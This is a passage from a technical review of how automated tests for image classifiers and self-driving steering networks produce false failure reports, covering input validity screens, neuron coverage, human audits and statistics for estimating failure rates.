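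Each test starts from a picture that the classifier gets right. A genetic algorithm then changes the model's internal numbers, keeps the most promising variants and recombines them. It tries to lower

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x)$$

where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the classifier's confidence that $x$ belongs to class $i$. When the fitness drops below zero, the classifier prefers another class, and the search stops and reports a failure.

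The table shows how many reported failures, at the larger of the two step sizes the team tried, came from inputs that the judges found valid and that still matched the original label.

| Task | Autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
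| Teddy bear | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| Pizza | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

Across both step sizes, 634 of the 1,819 reported failures (35%) were genuine. This is a lower limit because pictures on which the judges disagreed count as not genuine. The fair comparison is therefore with the last column of the earlier study's table.

The diffusion model's results show why a count of failures is a poor way to compare tools. On SVHN it produced the most failures of the three at this step size, 95, and the fewest genuine ones, 4. On CIFAR-10 it clearly did best, with 37 genuine failures against 5 for the adversarial network. (The text of the paper puts this at 32 times as many, but the counts give about seven times as many, or 32 more.)

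A fitness function like this one tends to change a picture's true label. It pushes the picture towards the point where the classifier's output changes, and for a good classifier that is about where a person would change the label too. Suppose the search gradually turns a 5 into a 6. A poor classifier may output 6 while the picture is still plainly a 5, which is a genuine failure. A perfect one outputs 6 only when the picture has become a 6, so every failure that the search reports is false. Consistent with this, Riccio and Tonella mention that in an earlier experiment of theirs, failing tests were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was of high quality. If the pattern holds more widely, the share of false reports grows as networks improve, and raw failure counts understate how much better the stronger of two networks is.

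Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps reduce the share of genuine failures, which was 38% with small steps and 33% with large ones in their counts. They attribute this to a limit that keeps the model's internal numbers within the range seen in training. In the earlier study, Feature Perturbations had such a limit and Sinvad didn't, which may explain why Sinvad did so much worse on SVHN and ImageNet.

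*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) takes the idea further by pulling the internal numbers towards their average, which makes the pictures more typical. Two judges, who didn't know how each picture was made, accepted 11 of 25 failing MNIST tests (44%) without this restriction and 80% at the best setting. With 25 pictures, the 44% could easily be off by 20 points, but the improvement is large. The restriction probably also means that the tests include fewer of the unusual inputs testers hope to find.

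Researchers have also begun to ask judges more than one question. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), people rate separately whether the picture still matches its label and how realistic it looks, and they can answer "unsure". The paper reports the share of "unsure" answers as a separate result, whereas Riccio and Tonella discarded the pictures on which their judges disagreed. The 2026 paper also treats a recognisable but cartoon-like picture as a doubtful test, while a single question about validity would not separate such pictures from realistic ones.

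### Invalid tests and neuron coverage

DeepTest's search keeps an altered frame if it activates a new neuron. This idea comes from *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced both neuron coverage and the DeepXplore tool. The paper mainly argues that ordinary code coverage is useless for neural networks, because ten test pictures ran every line of a network's code while activating less than 34% of its neurons. It also reports that aiming for neuron coverage makes the generated pictures more diverse. But it measures diversity as the average pixel difference between the generated pictures and their seed, so badly damaged pictures score even higher than usefully varied ones.

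Dola and colleagues found that tests their validator rejected raise neuron coverage, just as accepted tests do. In one example, they ran the first 100 valid and first 100 invalid tests from DeepXplore on a small MNIST network with 52 neurons. The valid tests activated 36 neurons, a coverage of 0.692. Adding the invalid tests raised the count to 42, a coverage of 0.808. A tester who aims for high coverage therefore has a reason to keep the invalid tests.

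The example compares 100 tests with 200, and adding 100 more valid tests instead might also have activated new neurons. The invalid tests alone reached a coverage of 0.673, slightly less than the valid ones. The figures also don't fit the paper's main table, where all of DeepXplore's tests together cover only 55.8% of the same network. A larger set of tests can't activate fewer neurons, so the two results must come from different settings or different runs.

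Across all networks, tools and four types of coverage, invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. A third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests, so the invalid tests' coverage could not be lower. Without DeepConcolic, the share is 59% (38 of 64).

If people can read most of the digits that the autoencoder rejects, much of the extra coverage may come from usable tests that look unlike the training data, and coverage is supposed to find such tests. These results show that coverage doesn't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar pictures, but they are weaker evidence that unreadable pictures inflate coverage.

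Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, studied the question from the other direction. They raised coverage deliberately and watched what happened to the pictures. They started from two standard methods for attacking networks, which look for a small change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ that makes the network fail, and added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly over the neurons. For one of the attacks, the full problem is

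$$\min_{\delta}\; \alpha \, L\big(h(x+\delta), y\big) + \lVert \delta \rVert_p + \lambda \sum_{l} \text{div}\big(\text{out}_l(x+\delta), U\big)$$

The first term rewards a wrong answer, and the second keeps the change small. The last term compares the activity in each layer $l$ with a perfectly even pattern $U$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The team generated 2,095 sets of 100 pictures for eight networks, including six classifiers and two driving networks of NVIDIA's design that ran on Udacity frames.

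They then checked whether sets with higher coverage also found more failures, looked more natural and produced a wider range of answers. They calculated 64 correlations for each question:

| Question | Strong positive link with coverage | Negative link |
|---|---|---|
| More failures found | 2 | 33 |
| More natural pictures | 1 | 44 |
| Wider range of answers | 3 | 21 |

Both strong links with failures came from a single MNIST network under one of the attacks. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 100,000, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. This drop comes partly from the set-up, because a search that must also spread activity over the neurons has less freedom to make the network fail. The result for naturalness is more relevant to false failure reports.

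Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how natural the pictures were with two computed scores and no human judges. One was the Inception Score, which Zhang and colleagues had considered and rejected for DeepRoad. It suits road frames badly because it is higher for sets that show many kinds of object, and one road looks much like another. The other was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of pictures with the originals using the features of a network trained on photographs. A higher FID means less natural pictures. FID suits this purpose better, but it doesn't measure whether a driver could steer by the picture.

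At an activation threshold of 0.2, the correlations between coverage and FID on the driving networks were 0.97 and 0.78 under one attack, and −0.22 and 0.50 under the other. According to the paper, raising coverage invariably raises FID, but several of the published correlations are slightly negative. At the higher thresholds, the method on average reduced one driving network's coverage, so those results are weak evidence of what a search for coverage would do. The team claims only a correlation and doesn't call coverage useless, but it warns against using coverage as the goal of a search, which is how DeepTest uses it.

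An experiment on MNIST suggests one reason why aiming for higher neuron coverage does not work as intended. Pictures of an 8 activate more neurons than pictures of most other digits, so the easiest way to activate more neurons was to make every digit more like an 8. When researchers altered 30 correctly classified pictures of each digit to raise coverage, the network classified 45% of the altered pictures as 8s.

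Other researchers had similar doubts about coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the failures credited to high coverage more likely come from the adversarial search that accompanies it. According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), studies found no significant link between coverage and errors on natural images, although a link does appear when the tests include adversarial images. In an experiment in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), retraining on coverage-driven tests raised coverage without a matching improvement in the network.

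*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* provides the most direct evidence on driving images, in a short passage near its end about running the released versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest. Many of the resulting images were driving scenes that had turned completely white but kept their original labels. The paper comments that "no human or program can predict a steering angle" from such an input.

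DeepTest's search can produce white frames by repeating its contrast edit, since two rounds near maximum strength turn even mid-grey asphalt white. Harel-Canada and colleagues write "many" without giving a number, and they ran the tools themselves instead of examining the images behind DeepTest's published count. Their finding therefore can't show how many of the 820 failures from DeepTest's search came from white frames.

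## Later inspection and screening of altered driving images

Nobody seems to have published an independent re-labelling of the failures that DeepTest and DeepRoad reported. The DeepTest team judged its own results, and Harel-Canada and colleagues, who reran DeepTest, did not ask people to judge the failures. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022), a survey of simulation for self-driving cars, repeats DeepTest's claim of thousands of errors and DeepRoad's objection about unrealistic pictures without testing either.

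The evidence on driving images therefore comes from newer tools. Most of them screen their images before counting failures, and a few research teams have asked people to judge a sample. A screen can mistakenly let an invalid image through, which may produce a false failure report, or reject a valid one, which may hide a real fault.

### Fifteen drivers and 118 altered videos

*AutoMT* comes closest to a human check of reported failures. Its test cases come from Udacity's recordings in California and from A2D2, a German dataset. It tests six networks, including Epoch, which was retrained to predict speed as well as steering. The tool picks a traffic rule that suits the scene, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. One model edits the image to add the pedestrian, and another turns the result into a short video. The tool then checks whether the network's median speed and steering fall within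 an allowed range. That range depends on how much the predictions of all six networks vary, so replacing one network with a more erratic one could change the results of the other five.

Fifteen licensed drivers watched the original and altered videos for 118 randomly chosen cases. They used a five-point scale to rate how reasonable the network's predicted motion was, given what the tool had changed.

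| | Drivers: not reasonable | Drivers: reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Tool: failure | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Tool: pass | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The 14.8% that the paper calls the false positive rate is a share of all cases. The tool reported a failure in 44.1% of cases, so the drivers considered about 34% of the reported failures false. They also objected to about a third of the passes. None of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 118, so they are probably shares of individual ratings.

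The drivers and the tool agreed 66% of the time. Two judges who reported failures at these rates but answered independently would agree about 50% of the time, so the tool detects something that drivers care about. But the drivers often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure of one third is therefore imprecise, and it can't be applied to DeepTest or DeepRoad, which used different edits and a different rule.

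Some of the disagreements were about how the car should drive rather than about the images. In one case, the tool added snow and the network kept its speed, which the drivers considered acceptable. The paper maintains that a car should slow down in snow as a matter of principle. In another case, the tool added a red light and counted slowing down as correct, while the drivers expected the car to stop.

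The drivers also rated how realistic the altered videos looked, giving an average of 3.61 out of 5. All 118 cases had passed the tool's automatic screen, but only 64.5% scored above neutral. In one video, trees had disappeared when the tool added pedestrians. Another looked blurred and unnaturally smooth. The paper doesn't report whether the less realistic videos produced more of the false failures.

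The screen has three checks. In the first, ChatGPT-4o compares the type of road before and after the edit. In the second, a language model checks whether the parts of the traffic rule are compatible. In the third, a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, decides whether the requested change is visible. Only 41% of the German cases and 48% of the Californian ones passed all three. Most of the others failed because the edit wasn't visible.

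Both of the screen's error rates are unknown. Nobody labelled the rejected cases, so some may have been usable, and the drivers' realism scores don't show how many accepted cases were invalid. None of the three checks tests whether the scene could occur or whether the road still bends the same way.

### Comparing the road before and after an edit

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, check the shape of the road directly. They use diffusion models to give images from a driving simulator a new season, location or kind of weather. Their networks should steer as before, provided that the road hasn't moved, so the screen works as follows:

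1. A segmentation network, which classifies each pixel, marks the road in the original image.
2. The same network marks the road in the edited image.
3. A similarity score compares the two road masks, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).
4. If the score is below 0.9, the tool discards the edited image and generates another.

Unlike the autoencoders in the classifier studies, this screen compares a test image with its seed, so it can detect when a straight road has become a bend.

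To choose the cut-off, Baresi and colleagues sorted 150 simulator images by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns, and compared the scores within and between these groups. They preferred losing some valid images to keeping invalid ones.

Participants then compared 108 pairs of original and edited images, half of which had passed the screen, and said whether both images showed the same road shape and direction of turn. For 87 pairs, at least two thirds of the participants gave the same answer.

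| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Screen: accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Screen: rejected | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports that the screen wrongly accepted 3% of images and wrongly discarded 18%, but both figures are shares of all 87 pairs. The screen accepted 3 of the 23 pairs that people considered different, or 13%, though with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 34%. It discarded 16 of the 64 pairs that people considered the same, or 25%. The table omits the 21 pairs without a clear majority, which were presumably the hardest.

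How much the screening matters depends on the editing method. Instruction editing follows a written command such as "change season to autumn" and can redraw the whole picture. The screen rejected about 48% of its images. It rejected under 1% of images from inpainting, which keeps the road and redraws everything else, and 12% from a third method that adds a refinement step to inpainting. In the survey, 6% of accepted pairs showed a different road and 44% of rejected pairs showed the same one. If those shares hold for instruction editing, then out of every 100 images about 3 are invalid but accepted and 21 are valid but discarded. The survey didn't examine whether the screen tends to discard one particular kind of scene. If it doesn't, discarding the 21 valid images mainly wastes computing time, since the tool can draw replacements.

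A road mask also can't show whether the road is slippery. Baresi and colleagues therefore excluded rain and snow, the two conditions DeepRoad used, arguing that a car may need a different steering angle when its tyres have less grip. However, they kept "winter" among their final nine conditions, and a picture edited to look like winter could easily contain snow.

### Failures on images that passed the screen

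The four networks that Baresi and colleagues tested left the lane or hit something 600 times in 108 simulated drives. The published results add up to 411 failures for instruction editing, 97 for inpainting and 92 for inpainting with refinement. People in a second survey rated the instruction-edited images the least realistic of the three kinds, although all the images in that survey had passed the screen.

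About two thirds of the failures come from the method with the least realistic pictures. The paper suggests that these pictures may mislead the networks into wrong decisions. But they are also the least like the training images, so the new conditions may simply have been hard for the networks. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to look at the frames just before each failure.

The diffusion models are too slow to run during a drive, so the researchers trained a faster network to imitate them. The 600 failures appear to have occurred on the faster network's images. How often the screen wrongly accepts or rejects those images is unknown, because the surveys used images from the diffusion models.

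After further training on a mixture of original and edited images, the networks misbehaved 35% less on average in the simulator's own weather and lighting. This suggests that they learned something relevant to driving from the edited images, although the paper reports no comparison with networks given the same extra training on only the original images. Images that make poor tests can also be useful for training, as NVIDIA's distorted viewpoints were.

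Baresi and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in a simulated city with traffic. In this test, the screen compared separate masks for the road, pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights. The edited images led to 25 red-light violations and 3 collisions, compared with none on the unedited images.

But a mask records a traffic light's position, not its colour. If an edit turns a red light greenish, the mask stays the same, the car drives on, and the simulator, in which the light is still red, logs a violation. The researchers set up the original editing step to preserve the traffic lights, but the faster network redraws the whole picture. They don't report checking the colour of the lights in the 25 cases, so this is a possible rather than a known source of false reports.

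### Limits based on what people can see

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used an experiment to set the kind of limit that DeepTest's "small" edits lacked. The task was to decide whether a photograph shows a car, so their numbers don't apply to steering, but the method could be repeated on road images.

They measure how much an edit changes a picture $x$ into $x'$ with

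$$\Delta_v(x, x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the picture} \\ 1 - \text{VIF}(x, x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. A value near 1 means that little is left. About 2,000 people took part. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then answered "car" or "not car". Hu and colleagues sorted the pictures by $\Delta_v$ and set the limit where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

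| Edit | Limit on ImageNet | Limit on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

A tester then generates only pictures within the limit and requires the network to be as accurate on them as on the originals. People can evidently cope with large changes, so the limit allows much stronger edits than the nearly invisible ones in many robustness tests.

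The table shows that the limits for one dataset don't apply to another, so anyone testing with Udacity frames would need a new experiment. Recognising a car at a glance is also a different task from judging a steering angle. VIF suits changes that affect each part of the picture locally, such as blur, noise and brightness, but it isn't designed for shifts and rotations. It therefore wouldn't solve the problem of shifted frames that are still labelled with the original steering angle.

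A second version of the requirement can be checked without knowing the correct answers. Like DeepRoad's rule, it compares the network's answers before and after the edit. Its limit is the point at which people start to change their answers. For contrast on ImageNet, this limit is 0.28, far below the accuracy limit of 0.77 in the table. On CIFAR-10, the limit for unchanged answers is 0.86, which is higher than the accuracy limit of 0.63. The limits are probably less precise than two decimal places suggest.

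The pass/fail rule can produce false reports as well. In one example, Hu and colleagues added noise within the limit, and the accuracy of a network called ResNet50 fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The network passes only if the top of the confidence range for the drop is zero or less. Here it is

$$0.45 + 1.645 \times 0.61 \approx 1.45$$

so the network fails, although the measurement is compatible with no drop at all. For a safety-critical system it is reasonable to demand proof that accuracy holds up. But this kind of failure means only that the proof is missing.

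### Training a screen on human labels

A single measure such as VIF may work well on one set of images and badly on another. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) combine thirteen measures and ask people about the doubtful cases. They tested this approach on two datasets, neither of which involves driving. One contains CIFAR-10 pictures that Hu's participants had labelled. The other contains pictures of power equipment on poles in South Korea, edited to simulate Canadian fog, rain or snow.

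InstructPix2Pix, the program that edited the power-grid images, also produces the weather in *AutoMT* and the instruction-edited scenes of Baresi and colleagues. Two people labelled the edited power-grid images, and experts from the company then checked that any damage to the equipment was still visible and that no new damage had appeared. Only 54% of the images in the final dataset were valid. The criteria were strict enough that unnatural lighting alone could fail an image, so the program may do better in driving tests. Still, a tester who didn't screen its output would run a considerable risk of using invalid images.

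The screen works in five steps:

1. People label some of the image pairs as valid or invalid.
2. The program calculates thirteen measures of how much each edited image differs from its original.
3. It trains a classifier to predict the human labels from these measures.
4. It accepts the classifier's answer wherever the classifier is confident enough.
5. It sends a few of the remaining pairs to a person, retrains the classifier and repeats until no pairs are left.

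On average, 3.3% of the images that the screen accepted were invalid, and it rejected 0.5% of the valid ones. Both figures are much better than those for the road masks, but they come from different images and from runs in which the program looked up stored labels, instead of asking people, for between a quarter and three quarters of the dataset. The comparison may also have favoured this method because it sends its most doubtful images for labelling. If the researchers then left those images out of the test along with the other training data, the remaining images were easier.

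The accuracy figures for the whole procedure also need careful reading, because they count every human label as correct. On the power-grid images, Ghobari and colleagues reached 96% accuracy with people labelling 19.5% of the dataset. All the counted errors were in the other 80.5%, so the classifier was wrong about 5% of the images it judged alone. On CIFAR-10, people had to label 82% of the dataset to reach 99% accuracy, which left only 18% to the classifier.

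VIF alone had a correlation of 0.70 with the human labels on the power-grid images but only 0.15 on CIFAR-10. Autoencoder reconstruction error, the basis of the validators in the classifier studies, had a correlation of 0.02 on the power-grid images. Ghobari and colleagues suspect that this autoencoder needed tuning for the new images. Either way, a screen that worked on one dataset may not work on another.

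### Changing the expected answer along with the image

All the screens so far are meant to ensure that an expected answer fixed in advance still holds after the image is altered. *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) instead changes the answer along with the image. The paper tests five networks that label every pixel of a street photograph as road, car, person and so on. When its tool pastes a car into a photograph, it also pastes the label "car" into the same place in the answer key. This avoids most of the trouble with outdated answers, but it is easier for pixel labels than for steering, where an added car might call for braking, swerving or no response.

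The pictures can still be impossible, and Woodlief and colleagues regard a failure on such a picture as a likely false positive. Before pasting a car, their tool checks three things:

- the vanishing point, where parallel lines such as the edges of the road seem to meet, lies in the same quarter of both photographs;
- the lower left corner of the car's outline will be on the road;
- the car is about as bright as the area that it will cover.

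These checks miss many flaws. The paper shows a car far too small for its position, a car with bright reflections on a cloudy day, and a car with no shadow. In another picture, the tool has pasted a car on top of a person walking a dog. A rule against overlapping pixels would have caught that, but it would also have removed every picture in which an added car partly hides something further away. Such scenes are common and useful for testing.

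Woodlief and colleagues also tried to train a network to recognise impossible images, using over 48,000 pictures from the original dataset and their tool. It learned to distinguish the two sources but not possible scenes from impossible ones, partly because nobody had labelled the generated pictures as possible or impossible. Checking 24,000 of them would have been impractical. Used as a screen, this network would have rejected generated pictures even when the edits were flawless.

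Some researchers filter the failures rather than the images. According to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), Han and Zhou use metamorphic relations to pick out genuine faults among the failures in automatically generated scenarios.

### A dust storm that looks too unusual

A screen that rejects unusual images will also reject images of real but unusual dangers that a tester may want to include. Dust storms, for example, are rare in most places, but *AutoMT* includes them in its tests, where the car should slow down.

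Baresi and colleagues trained an autoencoder on their driving networks' training images and used its reconstruction error to sort the new conditions by how unfamiliar they were. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were among the most familiar, while dust storms, forests and night were among the least. For instruction-edited images, the average error was 0.074 in the familiar group and 0.218 in the unfamiliar one.

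They used these errors only for sorting. A tester who screened out every image with an error above 0.1 would discard typical instruction-edited images of dust storms and night driving. This would happen even if the road mask were identical to the original's and a driver could easily follow the road, because the screen checks neither. In this experiment the unfamiliar group accounts for 252 of the 411 failures under instruction editing, and most of those 252 would be removed from the count. Some of them may well be false, given how unrealistic the pictures were, but the screen would remove genuine failures too.

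It would also treat the same weather differently depending on which tool generated it. The average error with inpainting reaches only 0.078 even in the least familiar conditions, so a typical inpainted dust storm would pass.

People can make the same mistake. In the study with 118 videos, one participant rated a scene as unrealistic because it showed a pedestrian on a road where pedestrians rarely appear. *AutoMT* defends the case as uncommon but valid. The rating scale did not distinguish rare scenes from impossible ones, so testers who removed every video with a low realism score might have discarded this one, even though a car that fails to slow down in that situation could kill someone.

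## What a failure count can support in a safety argument

A safety argument explains, with evidence for each step, why a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. Someone who cites altered-image tests in such an argument usually wants to show that a network has a fault, that it fails at a certain rate, or that it is safer than another network. One genuine failure is enough to show a fault. Estimating a failure rate requires valid tests that represent real driving. Comparing two networks also requires running both on the same tests with the same pass/fail rule.

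### Proving that a fault exists

To prove that a network has a fault, a tester can pick the most convincing report and ignore the rest. Suppose an altered frame shows a foggy left-hand bend. Several drivers look at it without seeing the network's output, and all of them would steer between 3° and 8° left. The network steers 20° right, and does so again when the tester repeats the run. The network has then produced a dangerous output for a readable image, even if every other report from the same tool is false.

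If the fog in a test image looks nothing like real fog, the failure shows only that the network fails on that kind of image. To show a fault that matters on the road, the tester would need a realistic image, ideally a photograph of real fog that produces the same error. For a network that takes several frames as input, the drivers would have to check the whole sequence.

DeepTest's 6,339 reports very likely include some faults of this kind, because many deviations in fog far exceeded the tolerance. But a large count adds little to this claim, because thousands of reports could come from one fault, and a count doesn't show how often that fault would matter in ordinary driving.

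### From reports to a failure rate

A reported failure rate needs two corrections, one to the number of failures and one to the number of tests:

$$\text{genuine failures} = \text{reports} \times \text{share confirmed genuine}$$

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{genuine failures}}{\text{valid tests}}$$

A test counts as valid here if a driver could steer by the image and the expected answer fits it. Suppose a tester runs a network on 1,000 altered images and the tool reports 300 failures. Reviewers find that 700 of the tests are valid and that 120 of the reported failures (40%) are genuine. The reported failure rate is 30%, but the corrected rate is 120/700, about 17%. Dividing the 120 by all 1,000 tests would give 12%, which is too low because it treats the 300 invalid tests as if the network had passed them.

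Correcting for invalid tests can also raise the failure rate. An almost black frame from a straight road is useless as a test, but a network that returns a steering angle of about 0° will pass it. If only 400 of the 1,000 tests were valid and 200 of the 300 failure reports were genuine, the rate would rise from 30% to 50%. A tester who checked only the failure reports would miss this increase, because most of the invalid tests are among the passes.

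Even the corrected rate applies only to the images in the test. To estimate a rate for the road, the tester has to weight each condition by how often the car meets it:

$$r_{\text{road}} = \sum_c w_c \, r_c$$

where $w_c$ is the share of driving in condition $c$ and $r_c$ is the failure rate in that condition. Suppose the network fails on 0.1% of clear frames, 2% of rainy ones and 17% of foggy ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 6.4%. If the car drives 90% of the time in clear weather, 9% in rain and 1% in fog, the rate on the road is 0.44%.

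Neither DeepTest nor DeepRoad weights its test images by how often a car would encounter such scenes. DeepTest's search is especially unsuited to estimating a failure rate because it chooses images by neuron coverage.

A failure rate per image is also hard to convert into a rate per kilometre, because one mistake can produce reports on many consecutive frames. For a safety argument, the tester would need to group consecutive failures into events and count the events.

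### Checking a sample of the reports

Reviewing thousands of images takes a lot of work, but a random sample can be enough. Suppose reviewers check 200 randomly chosen reports and find 120 genuine. The estimated share is 60%, and a standard approximation gives its 95% confidence interval:

$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200}} \approx 0.60 \pm 0.07$$

The true share of genuine reports is therefore probably between about 53% and 67%. If the tool made 3,000 reports, about 1,800 are genuine, with a range of roughly 1,600 to 2,000. To calculate a failure rate, the tester also needs to estimate how many tests are valid, using a random sample of all tests, including those that passed.

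This calculation assumes that the 200 reports are independent, and driving frames often aren't. If the reports came from 20 short clips with ten nearly identical frames each, the reviewers might give the same verdict on all ten frames in a clip. The sample would then contain only 20 independent verdicts, and the interval would widen to roughly 40% to 80%. A better sample would take one frame from each of 200 stretches of road.

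The interval doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes either. If they misjudge the same kind of image every time, a bigger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong answer. Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as reasonable driving, as the drivers who rated *AutoMT*'s videos did, so an audit should report how often its reviewers disagreed.

Testers should sample the failure reports separately for each transformation. A random sample of 200 from DeepTest's 6,339 reports would contain about 140 foggy images but only about two shifted ones. Testers could learn almost nothing from it about shifts, the transformation most likely to make the expected steering angle wrong.

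An overall share of genuine reports also stops being accurate when the mix of reports changes. Suppose a tool makes 4,000 reports in fog, of which 90% are genuine, and 1,000 on shifted frames, of which 20% are genuine. Overall, 76% are genuine. The developers then improve the network's performance in fog, and the next test gives 500 reports in fog and 1,000 on shifted frames. If the share in each group hasn't changed, 650 of the 1,500 reports are genuine, or 43%. A tester who reused the old 76% would estimate 1,140 genuine reports.

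With separate samples, the estimated number of genuine failures is

$$\hat{G} = \sum_t N_t \, \hat{p}_t$$

where $N_t$ is the number of reports for transformation $t$ and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share that reviewers confirmed in its sample. In this example, a sample of 100 shifted-frame reports would estimate their share to within about 8 percentage points. A single random sample of 200 from the original 5,000 reports would contain only about 40 of them, giving a margin of about 12 points.

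DeepTest's manual check found very different shares of false failure reports for the Rambo and Epoch networks, so the share for one network is a poor guide to the share for another.

### Comparing two networks

Raw failure counts can rank two networks in the wrong order. Suppose network A has 300 reported failures, of which 120 are genuine, and network B has 200, of which 160 are genuine. B looks safer by the raw count, but if both networks ran on the same 700 valid tests, A failed 17% of them and B failed 23%.

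Using the same images for both networks also makes it easier to rule out chance. Suppose 90 images caused genuine failures in both networks, 30 only in A and 70 only in B. If the networks were equally good, the 100 images on which only one failed would split roughly evenly, usually between 40–60 and 60–40. A 30–70 split is strong evidence that A does better on this kind of image, provided the images are independent.

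Whether A is *safer* still depends on how dangerous the failures are. A's 30 might be swerves into oncoming traffic, while B's 70 might be slight drifts towards an empty verge. If A is better in fog and B in low sun, the ranking also depends on where and when the cars will drive.

The published driving tests don't meet these requirements. DeepTest gave each network its own tolerance, and the search produced different images for each. DeepRoad used one threshold for all its networks, but nobody checked which of its generated images were valid. Its rule can also favour a network that barely responds to the road.

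### What remains after removing the false reports

Discounting false reports corrects the failure count but does not change the network. In the first example, the rate fell from 30% to 17% because the tester had miscounted, so the drop is not evidence that the network improved.

False passes remain in the results too. Suppose reviewers rechecked the 580 valid tests without a genuine failure and found a dangerous output in 29 of them. The total would then be 149 failures in 700 tests, or 21%. An audit that samples only failure reports cannot find these cases, so it can lower the failure count but not raise it.

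Nor would a perfect score prove much. If a network passed all 700 valid tests and every pass was correct, its true failure rate on such images could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{700} \approx 0.43\%$$

at 95% confidence. At 20 frames per second, that would allow an average of one bad frame every 12 seconds. The calculation assumes 700 independent images, and it doesn't cover conditions that were absent from the test. A network tested only in fog and rain might fail when low sun shines into the camera, or when a lorry hides the lane lines.

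### DeepTest's retraining result

Tian and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence, that training on their altered images can improve a network. They added fog and rain to frames from one Udacity recording and retrained the Epoch network on a random 66% of the altered images plus its original training data. They measured its error on the other 34% and on the unaltered versions of those frames.

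| Epoch's error | Foggy images | Rainy images | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| After retraining | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

If these are root mean square errors, like the paper's other accuracy figures, Epoch was hardly using the foggy images before retraining. Its error of 0.18 was little better than the roughly 0.21 that Du and colleagues calculated for a network that always steers straight ahead. After retraining, Epoch did about as well in artificial fog as it had on clear frames.

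The same filters produced the images for retraining and testing, so Epoch, the retrained network, could have learned to ignore Photoshop haze without learning anything about real fog. Nobody tested it on real fog or rain.

The random split is a further problem, because neighbouring frames in the recording are almost identical. When 66% of the frames go into training, the chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is among them is

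$$1 - 0.34^2 \approx 88\%$$

For most test images, the network had probably trained on a nearly identical picture with the same weather effect and nearly the same steering angle, so it could have done well by memorizing that stretch of road. The retrained network made smaller errors on rainy frames (0.07) than on the clear originals (0.09). This fits the explanation because the retraining included rainy pictures from this recording but, going by the description, no clear ones.

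A better experiment would test the network on a different road and compare it with a network retrained on the same frames without fog or rain. That would separate the effect of the weather from the effect of extra training on the original road. A claim about real weather would also need footage of real fog and rain.

The result is weak evidence that many of DeepTest's artificial fog images were still readable. If the fog had hidden the road, Epoch should have had difficulty regaining its old accuracy, although memorising neighbouring frames could again explain part of the improvement. The result doesn't establish that retraining makes a car safer in fog.

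### From prediction errors to a moving car

Tests like DeepTest's are offline, so the network's output has no effect on the next image. In an online (or closed-loop) test, the network steers a real or simulated car, and its output affects the next image. A small error can then grow as the car drifts, or the network can correct a large one before it causes harm. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) argues that average prediction error is a poor guide to performance on the road because testers cannot trace how individual, possibly small, errors lead to a failure.

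Ul Haq and colleagues compared the two kinds of test directly in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* They tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda with PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. Komanda is another recurrent network from the Udacity challenge. They chose 90 scenarios so that every pair of settings, such as a road type and a kind of weather, appeared at least once.

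In the offline test, the simulator drove the car and the network predicted a steering angle for each recorded image. The network failed if its average error over the whole scenario was 2.5° or more. In the online test, the network drove, and it failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

| Network | Passed both | Failed online only | Failed offline only | Failed both |
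|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

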